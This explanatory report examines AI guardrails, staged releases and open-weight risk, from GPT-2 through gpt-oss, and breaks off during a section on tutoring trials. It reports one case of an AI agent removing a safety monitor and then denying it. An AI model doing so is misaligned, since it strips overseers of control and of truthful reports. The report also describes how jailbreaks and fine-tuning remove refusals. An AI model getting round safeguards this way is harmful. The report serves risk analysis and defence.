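# Guardrails and staged rollout of AI systems: ten cases and what they show about benefit and harm

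## What guardrails and staged rollouts are, and how their effects can be measured

A guardrail, or safeguard, is any limit on a deployed AI system's behaviour, uses or users. Some guardrails are built into the model, some are placed around it, and some exist only in a contract or a law. A rollout strategy determines who gets the system, when, and what its makers have to learn before more people get it. In a staged deployment, a small group gets the system first and access widens in steps, so that the makers can learn, fix problems or stop between steps.

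Guardrails and staged rollouts matter because the same model can leave people better or worse off. A language model that can coach a pupil through an equation can also just hand over the answer. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company patch them or help a criminal break in, and the field calls such abilities dual-use. It seems fairly obvious that whether a model helps or harms can depend on its limits and on how people introduce it. Showing that it did in a particular place, with particular people, is much harder, and much of the difficulty comes from simple arithmetic about rare events.

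### The layers of a guardrail

The innermost layer is training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples of good and bad answers, so that it tends to decline requests for things like a nerve-agent recipe. But users keep finding jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its guardrails, and anyone who has the model's parameters can remove this tendency with more training. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a framework for companies that build general-purpose models, therefore recommends checking before release whether further fine-tuning can undo the safety features.

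A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that scores each request or answer for how dangerous it looks and blocks or reroutes any that score above a cut-off. The developer can move the cut-off or retrain the classifier on recent jailbreaks without changing the main model. With a fallback, a blocked request goes to a less capable model, and the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with classifiers of this kind.

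Product design can also act as a guardrail. For example, a tutoring app can offer hints but withhold solutions, and an office assistant can ask a person to confirm before it sends money. Access rules determine who can use a system. Under restricted access, which companies often call trusted access, only vetted people or organisations may use a model or some of its abilities. Contracts add terms of use, but these work only if someone can see what the customer is doing and is willing to enforce them. The law can require or override any of the other guardrails.

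Developers stack these layers because they fail in different ways. If a trained refusal lets through 5% of harmful requests and a classifier also lets through 5%, the pair would let through 0.25%, provided the two fail independently. But they often fail on the same requests. A prompt that disguises a question about poisons as a chemistry exercise may well get past both, so the real rate for a stack will usually be higher than the product of the individual rates.

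### Who can set a limit

A model's developer can set guardrails, and the organisation that deploys it (a hospital, a school, an app company) can add its own, as can a customer, a regulator or a court. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, covers how the first few of these should fit together. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, outside developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Most of the rules are defaults, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that users and developers can change them, with firm limits only where people need protection.

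The details of such a hierarchy matter more than its outline. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command much the same. One item, control over the side effects of a model's actions, had moved from the root level, which only OpenAI can alter, to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change but relayed the view that it may make little difference in practice.

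Customers can push for fewer limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Courts tend to get involved only after somebody sues over a harm. Inside a company, it can be unclear who is able to stop a release. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, urges OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the firm's Safety Advisory Group. It also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

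### From internal use to open weights

Partnership on AI's guidance sorts releases into four types. In closed development, only staff and a few outside testers use the model. A research release presents a technique or a demonstration version that would need much more work before anyone could sell it. Under restricted hosted access, the public can use the model, but only through an app or programming interface that the provider controls and can monitor. Open access releases the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. The guidance dates from when Google's chatbot was called Bard, but these categories still work.

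Most staged deployments use hosted access, where a company can release a model to its own staff, then to vetted testers, then to paying subscribers, then to everyone, and can turn back at any point. Moving from hosted access to open weights is a different kind of step because the developer cannot reverse it, even after finding a mistake. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer can neither recall it nor enforce limits on it, and Partnership on AI notes that the developer will in effect be unable to decommission whatever others build from it. An update can also amount to a new release, since a chatbot that gains video or a connection to live databases has abilities that the original tests did not cover. The guidance advises repeating the checks in such cases.

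### What the general rules require in late 2026

None of the general rules considered here requires an official's approval before a release. OpenAI's Model Spec could not require it, because it is the company's own document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the version of 29 October 2026, which groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. For example, Constantin recalls that a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

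California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has legal force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions on other dates, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up reporting of critical safety incidents, and extends whistleblower protections. Large developers must also update their framework every year and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). Longterm Wiki's *SB 53* gives the thresholds as more than $500 million in revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It also says that incidents must be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours when danger is imminent.

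The act does not control releases. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that it creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. Earlier proposals for a "kill switch" and third-party audits were dropped before the act passed, according to Steptoe, another law firm. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

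New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up and that mandated transparency at least holds developers to safety commitments. The benefit depends on what those commitments are. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave no company an overall grade above C+. Its reviewers found that the published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, properly independent audits and clear authority to decide. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line. These are expert judgements with discretionary weights, from an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, but the missing thresholds are documented.

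In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. The code gives them one recognised way to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act, which scheduled the Commission's power to fine them to begin in August 2026. Developers of the riskiest models who sign the code write a safety framework and report to the EU's AI Office on each such model, but they do not need the office's permission to launch.

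The US has moved closer to requiring government approval before AI models are released, but does not yet require it. An order of June 2026 set up a review of powerful models before launch, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the review as voluntary and says the government has no authority to approve or block anything. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. By then, senators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relaying Reuters, adds that the negotiators disagreed over who would run the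 safety tests and had released no text. In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A government can still stop a model by other means, as the US Commerce Department did when it used export-control powers to stop Fable 5.

### What a classifier costs

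Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and runs a classifier that blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 99 harmful requests and lets one through (a false negative). It also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests (false positives). About 99 of every 100 blocked requests are false positives, although the classifier is right 99% of the time on both kinds of request, because harmful requests are so rare. If 10,000 of the million were harmful, the same classifier would block 9,900 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones, so half its blocks would be correct.

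Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% changes the picture a great deal:

| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful stopped | Harmful let through | Harmless blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | about 1,000 | 8% |

Getting the middle row's results requires a better classifier. Raising the cut-off on the existing one also lets more harmful requests through, and may give results like the bottom row's. In the bottom row, about 9,000 more people get their answer than in the top row, but nine more harmful requests get through. The top row therefore has roughly 1,000 extra wrongful refusals for each extra harmful request stopped. That would be absurd if the harmful requests were for help with insults, but many people would accept it if they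 were for help with a pathogen. Some developers deliberately build in this kind of safety margin by blocking requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

The 99% figure also holds only if each harmful request comes once, but attackers try again. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so a classifier protects much better when the provider also notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

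### What a pilot cannot see

A staged rollout is meant to reveal problems while few people are exposed to them, but it is more likely to miss rare problems. If a harm affects each user independently with probability p, the chance that a pilot with n users contains no cases is (1 − p)^n. For a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 and a pilot of 1,000 users, that chance is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. If the system later had ten million users, the same harm would affect about 1,000 of them.

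If a harm affects a fraction p of users, a pilot of n users has a 95% chance of including at least one case when (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users therefore requires a pilot of about 30,000. The rule also limits what can be concluded when a pilot finds no cases among n users, since one can then be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/n. For a pilot of 1,000 users, that limit is 3 in 1,000.

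Even the figure of 30,000 is optimistic, because it assumes that pilot users resemble later ones, that the harm appears before the pilot ends, and that someone recognises and reports it. Volunteers and vetted professionals often differ from later users. If only one case in ten is reported, the figure rises to 300,000.

Harms that also happen without AI are even harder to measure. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 suffers some injury anyway and the system adds 1 in 10,000. A single injury among users can't show that the system caused it, so evaluators have to compare the injury rate among users with the rate among similar people without the system. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1.6 million people in each group. Crash records for driverless cars such as Waymo's have the same problem and become informative only over very large mileages.

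A regulator deciding whether to approve a model before release can rely on laboratory tests and small pilots. These may well show whether the model can write working attack code, but they cannot show whether it will badly affect one user in 10,000. The case for requiring approval is therefore strongest for abilities that a laboratory can test and releases that nobody can take back. Dealing with rare harms to ordinary users requires some power to act after launch.

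### Four kinds of evidence

Developers can test a guardrail directly. For example, the makers of a program that warns pharmacists when two prescribed drugs may interact badly could run it on 300 pairs known to be dangerous and count the warnings. This test is cheap, quick and possible before anyone uses the program, but the result depends on which pairs they choose. By the rule of three, even a program that flags all 300 could still miss 1% of similar pairs.

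Researchers could instead go into pharmacies and count how often a warning leads the pharmacist to change the prescription. This is a process measure, which records what the system or its users do. The results can be poor even when the system did well in the test, because people who see too many false alarms stop reading the warnings.

To find out whether patients are healthier, researchers need an outcome measure, such as hospital admissions, and a comparison group of people or places without the program or with another version of it. Pharmacies that volunteer for new software probably differ from those that don't, so the best comparison comes from a randomised trial, which assigns pharmacies to the program by chance and lets researchers credit later differences to it. The outcome may not change even if the process measure did. A finding of "no significant difference" could mean that most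 of the changed prescriptions would have done no damage, or that the trial was too small to detect a modest gain.

Monitoring after release collects complaints, incident reports and usage logs from everyone who has the program. It covers enough people to detect rare harms, and it reveals uses that nobody foresaw. But it has no comparison group, so forty reports of harm among two million users could reflect a dangerous product or chance, and usually nobody knows how many cases went unreported. A company that announces one of these four results often implies another, most commonly that a guardrail has made people safer because it passed its tests.

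### The cost of holding back

Every limit and every delay also withholds some benefit. A classifier may wrongly block a student who asks an odd question, or a security engineer whose work on fixing a flaw resembles an attack. When an ability is dual-use, refusals affect legitimate experts most, because their questions most resemble the dangerous ones. A fallback reduces this problem, and vetted access can remove much of it for those who pass the vetting.

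The harm from delay can also be estimated. If a system spares 1 in 1,000 users a serious injury each year, withholding it from a million people for a year allows 1,000 injuries it would have prevented. Suppose it may also cause equally serious injuries, at an unknown rate. If it causes none among 1,000 pilot users in a year, a rate as high as 3 in 1,000 is still plausible. That is three times the benefit, so launching to the whole million could cause 2,000 more injuries in a year than it prevents. If it causes none among 30,000 users in a year, the highest plausible rate falls to 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the benefit, and further years of delay are hard to defend.

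Harms from releasing an AI system get much more attention than benefits lost by delaying it. A user harmed by a chatbot may sue, and SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents. Nobody has to report on the people an earlier release would have helped, and those people will rarely know that it would have.

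## Releasing model weights in stages: GPT-2 in 2019 and open-weight models since

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the episode, explains that the company feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media.

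The four versions differed mainly in size, and larger ones tended to write more coherently. OpenAI could therefore watch how people used a small version before deciding whether to release the next. The company also hoped that the wait would give researchers time to build defences and the public time to grow more suspicious of what it read. But OpenAI could not take back a model once it was released. If the August model had caused trouble, the company could only have cancelled the November one.

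### What OpenAI learned between the stages

Four outside institutions got early access, under a non-commercial agreement, through a secure interface, or both. Kreps and McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers would believe GPT-2's news stories. They fed the opening of a real *New York Times* article to three sizes of the model, had each write 20 continuations, and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger versions' stories credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article.

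Picking the best outputs by hand makes the model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study with an automatic pipeline. The gap between the two largest versions was smaller than the gap between the 355-million and 774-million ones, and it came mainly from the largest version's best outputs, with less difference on average. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away. By this measure, the August release had already brought most of the added danger, and the final three months of waiting probably prevented little. Credibility ratings don't measure whether such stories would change what people did.

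A simple classifier based on words and word pairs could tell the smallest GPT-2 model's text from human text with 88% accuracy, but managed only 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI made a stronger detector by retraining another language model, and it reached about 95% on the largest version. Half the passages in that test came from GPT-2, a far higher share than a website would face. If only 1% of posts were machine-written, about five of every six posts flagged by such a detector would be human-written.

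Solaiman and colleagues also found that detectors trained on text from a large version worked well on text from a small one, but detectors trained on the small version's text worked badly on the large version's. This is a problem for a staged release because defenders get the small model first. OpenAI worked around it in May by publishing sample text from all four versions, including the two it was still withholding. Retraining was a harder problem. When researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing, it began to reproduce each ideology fairly quickly, and an existing detector caught only a small percentage of the text it produced.

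OpenAI also monitored public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, most of whom had little technical understanding, but no sign that they were building anything. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. There was also no comparison group, so the lack of observed misuse could mean that OpenAI's caution worked or that GPT-2 was never much use for propaganda.

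### Replication, and the complaint about publicity

Students at two universities reproduced GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding the full model. One, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to prove that it was feasible. OpenAI concluded that secrecy would not work once it had described the model and released the smaller versions, because motivated people could reproduce the larger ones. If students could do this within nine months, a well-funded government presumably could too.

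Some machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Others objected that academics could not check or build on a model they did not have. A group that had built its own fake-news generator, Grover, argued for releasing large generators because they are also good at detecting generated text. Its largest model detected text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. OpenAI replied that release helps defenders but also enables misuse, and that no defence is impenetrable. It could also point to its four research partners and its published samples.

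I would not dismiss either complaint.

OpenAI said that press coverage of its announcement prompted discussion among would-be misusers. The company also chose who would examine the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it if they shared unflattering results. People were already building code-completion and writing tools on the smaller versions, but nobody measured what they lost by waiting for the largest.

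### From bigger models to bigger audiences

In the years after GPT-2, the leading American companies mostly kept their weights on their own servers and sold access, which changed the meaning of "staged release." OpenAI had released GPT-2 to everyone in progressively larger versions, but a company that hosts its model can instead give the same version to more people over time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave vetted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview first. Partnership on AI advises developers to try frontier models in limited settings before full deployment, and to decide in advance when they would restrict a model to fewer uses, suspend it for repairs or retire it.

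A company can also begin with hosted access and publish the weights later, but this depends on keeping the weights secure in the meantime. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Once a model's weights are released, people can run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see their requests or cut off their access. Users can leave out any classifier that the developer ran alongside the model. They can also train away its refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened refusals while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. Licences do not help much either. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used in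 Chinese military work.

### gpt-oss: attacking the model before releasing it

OpenAI returned to open-weight language models in August 2025 with gpt-oss, which came in two sizes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had postponed the release twice that summer. He said the second delay was for more safety tests, because the company could not take the weights back once it released them.

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that a determined attacker would alter the model first. So OpenAI's researchers took the attacker's role, using the larger gpt-oss model. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but could not build one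 as good from scratch.

They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer expert questions, and had it look for errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on harder puzzles and on simulated networks.

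The threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model counts as "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get anyway, in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with other models rather than testing it with novices. The other models were o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High, and three open-weight models that anyone could download.

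The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. It was worse than human experts at debugging protocols. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 model with browsing. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

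Comparing a retrained gpt-oss with rival open models is a much better test than counting refusals. It made gpt-oss look worse relative to its rivals, because the researchers did not retrain those models and so understated what they could do. But if each release is compared only with what is already available, a series of releases could each add a little risk and pass, even as the total risk grew. A fixed threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" capability level, prevents this only if developers stick to it. Attackers could also use training methods developed in 2027 to make weights released in 2025 more dangerous than the original test showed.

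OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biological material in gpt-oss's original training data, a safeguard that would have been harder to undo. This seems to have achieved little, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way.

### How far behind open-weight models are

If an open-weight model soon matches a restricted one, the restriction buys only the time in between. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from an organisation that campaigns for open models, estimates the lag from the length of task that models can complete. For cybersecurity there are figures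 from the research group Epoch AI, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise, and from Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Ability | Date in 2026 | Open-weight models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, best overall | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General, best American | December | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
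| Length of task | September | Several | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | October | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Cybersecurity | July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by about three or four months in general ability and by roughly four to seven in cybersecurity. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows each day until a better open model appears. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July 2026, but Epoch's later figure does not suggest further narrowing.

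A model that is only a few months behind on a general index can still be far behind in a particular ability. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index at launch. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% in a British and American test of hacking ability that July, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

Claude Mythos Preview allows a more direct estimate of how much time a restricted release can give defenders. It dates from April and scores 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, while the best open-weight model in late October scored 160. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests, but they suggest that defenders with access to a restricted model get a head start of at least six months over anyone relying on open weights. Companies may also have had their models privately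 for some time before release, and defenders could use that time too if they were given access.

### Restriction or resilience

Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose a tiered approach in which developers would publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable, and would otherwise limit access. They don't treat the lack of a catastrophe to date as evidence of safety, because models are becoming more capable and nobody can undo a release.

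Such a rule would preserve many of the benefits of open models. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal, and a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori. Neither use requires a model close to a danger threshold. The rule would place greater limits on researchers who want to examine the inner workings of the most capable models, and on firms that want to run those models privately.

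Enforcement is the greater difficulty. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The least cautious developer able to build such a model therefore sets the level of risk for everyone. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so American and European rules cannot govern their development.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They therefore want to reduce risk in ways other than aligning models and stopping their spread, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience could mean patching software faster or improving surveillance for disease outbreaks. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing things down can provide valuable time, and Özcan and colleagues call for investment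 in public readiness alongside their tiers. The two groups disagree mostly about how much society can rely on restriction.

That depends largely on how quickly defenders can use a head start. Suppose they have six months before an open model catches up. If they fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months, they will have fixed seven-eighths by then, and the restriction will have achieved most of its purpose. If they need four years to fix half, as they might with old hospital equipment, they will have fixed about 8%. A six-month restriction does little for those hospitals unless somebody also pays to replace the equipment faster. For biological threats, where a new vaccine or better ventilation can take years, a delay of a few months helps even less, and the case for tiers depends on persuading every capable developer to hold back for much longer.

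## A maths tutor with and without limits: trials in schools

The limits on a tutoring program restrict the same pupils they are meant to help, whereas developers who withhold a model's weights are trying to stop strangers from misusing it. The main danger with a tutoring program is that pupils will hand in correct work without learning anything. Researchers can measure this quite directly by giving pupils an exam without the program.

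### The Turkish trial

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested a maths tutor with and without limits in a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils from about fifty classes in grades nine to eleven took part. The trial's four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's maths. The researchers described the trial in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in 2025.

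In each session described in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (Dolan, 2026), the teacher first explained a topic and solved examples on the board, as usual. Pupils then worked on practice problems with whatever help the researchers had assigned them. Finally, they put away their laptops, books and notes and took an exam on the same concepts. Independent graders marked the practice work and the exam, and both counted towards pupils' course grades.

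One group practised with a textbook and class notes. A second used GPT Base, a chat window like ChatGPT's that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 with a single instruction, to act as a maths tutor. The third used GPT Tutor, which had the same model and window but hidden instructions designed by teachers. These told the model to give hints one step at a time and to withhold the answer. They also included the correct solution to each problem so that the model would not invent one.

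GPT Tutor combined a limit on what the program could reveal with a fix for its mistakes. Without the fix, GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Every pupil with GPT Tutor had both changes, so the trial doesn't show how much the limit alone would have helped. A current model would rarely get such problems wrong, so a pupil who copied from it would usually copy correct working.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than the textbook group's, and pupils with GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. These percentages are relative, so if the textbook group had averaged 30 out of 100, the other two would have averaged about 44 and 68. In the exam, the GPT Base group's grades were 17% lower than the textbook group's, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group.

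How pupils used the tutors may explain these results. Judging by the chat logs, most pupils with GPT Base just asked for the answer, and many copied it without understanding it. Pupils with GPT Tutor more often tried the problem themselves and asked for help.

On practice work alone, a school would have ranked GPT Tutor first, GPT Base second and the textbook last. Practice grades measure the process rather than the outcome, and a trial of a clinical assistant in Kenya found a similar gap between better work and better outcomes. The pupils' own impressions were also unreliable. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than they really had. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, notes that even high achievers were too optimistic.

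Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely mitigated the harm. The safeguards did not make pupils better at maths than a textbook would have. On this evidence, a school with no AI would not improve its exam results by buying GPT Tutor, but a school whose pupils already do their homework with an ordinary chatbot might gain a good deal if those pupils switched to it.

Even the claim about harm needs some care, because a trial can fail to detect a small loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) treats the result as suggestive but not conclusive evidence that better design can mitigate the damage. The direct comparison between the two programs is more useful. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put GPT Tutor's advantage over GPT Base in the exam at 0.18 standard deviations, which would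 move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile.

### Two trials in which open access helped

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected that limiting access to an AI tutor would help students, and found the opposite. In a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook before a multiple-choice test that paid 25 cents for each correct answer. Some had only the text, and others also had an AI tutor that used GPT-4 and looked up passages in the course material. One group could use the tutor throughout, while another had to read alone for the first ten minutes. Nobody had the text or the tutor during the test.

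Students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), so it is safer to conclude that the delay brought no benefit than that it did harm. Fischer and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction beforehand, so they are unlikely to have gone looking for this result.

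The researchers think the wait disrupted students' study, because those who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor became available, while the others consulted it gradually. But the students who waited also had only 15 minutes with the tutor instead of 25, so the trial can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of having less time with a useful tool.

The result also doesn't contradict the Turkish one as directly as it seems to. The limit in Berlin was a delay, after which the tutor would answer freely. Fischer and colleagues did not test a tutor that gave hints and withheld answers, and their students had no homework that the tutor could do for them.

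Contractor and Reyes did give students a task they could hand over to AI. They asked 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write a 500-word essay on it in 35 minutes. One group could use ChatGPT or any other generative AI. In an unaided test immediately afterwards, the group without AI averaged 56.3% and the group with it scored 7.2 points more. A week later the gap had shrunk to 3.9 points, which again narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068).

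Students in the AI group cheated more often on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for roughly a fifth of the gain on that test. They saw no cheating on the second test, so the smaller gain there is probably the better guide.

They also read the ChatGPT logs. Of the students who used AI, about 61% worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain things; 9% had it do the work for them; and 27% did both. Graders rated the essays of students who had AI do the work far above those of students without AI, by 1.5 standard deviations. A week later, when everyone wrote without help, that advantage was gone. This fits what happened in Turkey, but the 9% was only about seven students, and they chose to work that way, so they might have learned little with a textbook too.

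Experiments that steer people towards one way of using the same tool are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the Turkish trial. In four of them, pushing learners to do their own thinking raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, a tutor with built-in support did no better than plain ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice made students paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam scores. So limits on a tutor often help, but getting students to use it differently does not guarantee that they learn more.

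### Supervised tutors and study mode

Google and Eedi, a maths platform that British schools use, tested a different guardrail, in which a human tutor reads every message the AI drafts before the pupil sees it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes their trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave them either a pre-written hint or a chat. Human tutors wrote the messages in some chats. In others, LearnLM, a model that Google had trained for teaching, drafted them, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one.

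The tutors approved 76.4% of 3,617 drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, such as deleting an emoji. A later review of their edits found five factual errors and no harmful messages. By the rule of three, finding no harmful messages is consistent with a rate of up to about one in 1,200. Nearly half of the edits dealt with pacing, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience.

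When pupils then moved to a new topic, they got its first question right 66.2% of the time after a LearnLM chat, 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor alone, and 56.2% after a hint. The true advantage over human tutors could be zero, since the plausible range for the 5.5-point difference is −1.4 to 12.4 points. The advantage over hints is much more certain. But no pupils used LearnLM without a supervisor, so the trial didn't test how much the supervision mattered. Supervision also takes a tutor's time, although 14 of the 17 tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was that it let them help several pupils at once.

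*StudentBench*, published in September 2026, tested AI tutors without a supervisor. It randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor for material from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. The AI tutors decided what to teach and wrote their own practice problems. Students learned about as much from the AI tutors as from the human tutors, with a difference of less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers excluded sessions with low effort, very fast answers or frequent switching between browser tabs. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of teaching quality, but it removes many of the students a school would worry about most.

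OpenAI's study mode is closer to GPT Tutor. It is a set of instructions, written with teachers, that has ChatGPT guide students through the work and check their understanding along the way. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from a randomised trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for two exams. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than students who used Google and YouTube with AI summaries switched off. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

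The company compared study mode with no AI at all, so its trial helps show whether students should have an AI tutor, but not whether study mode teaches them more than ordinary ChatGPT would have. Testing that would require a third group with the unrestricted version, like the one in Turkey.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Learners | Assigned work the AI could do | When they were tested | Unaided result, against no AI |
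|---|---|---|---|---|
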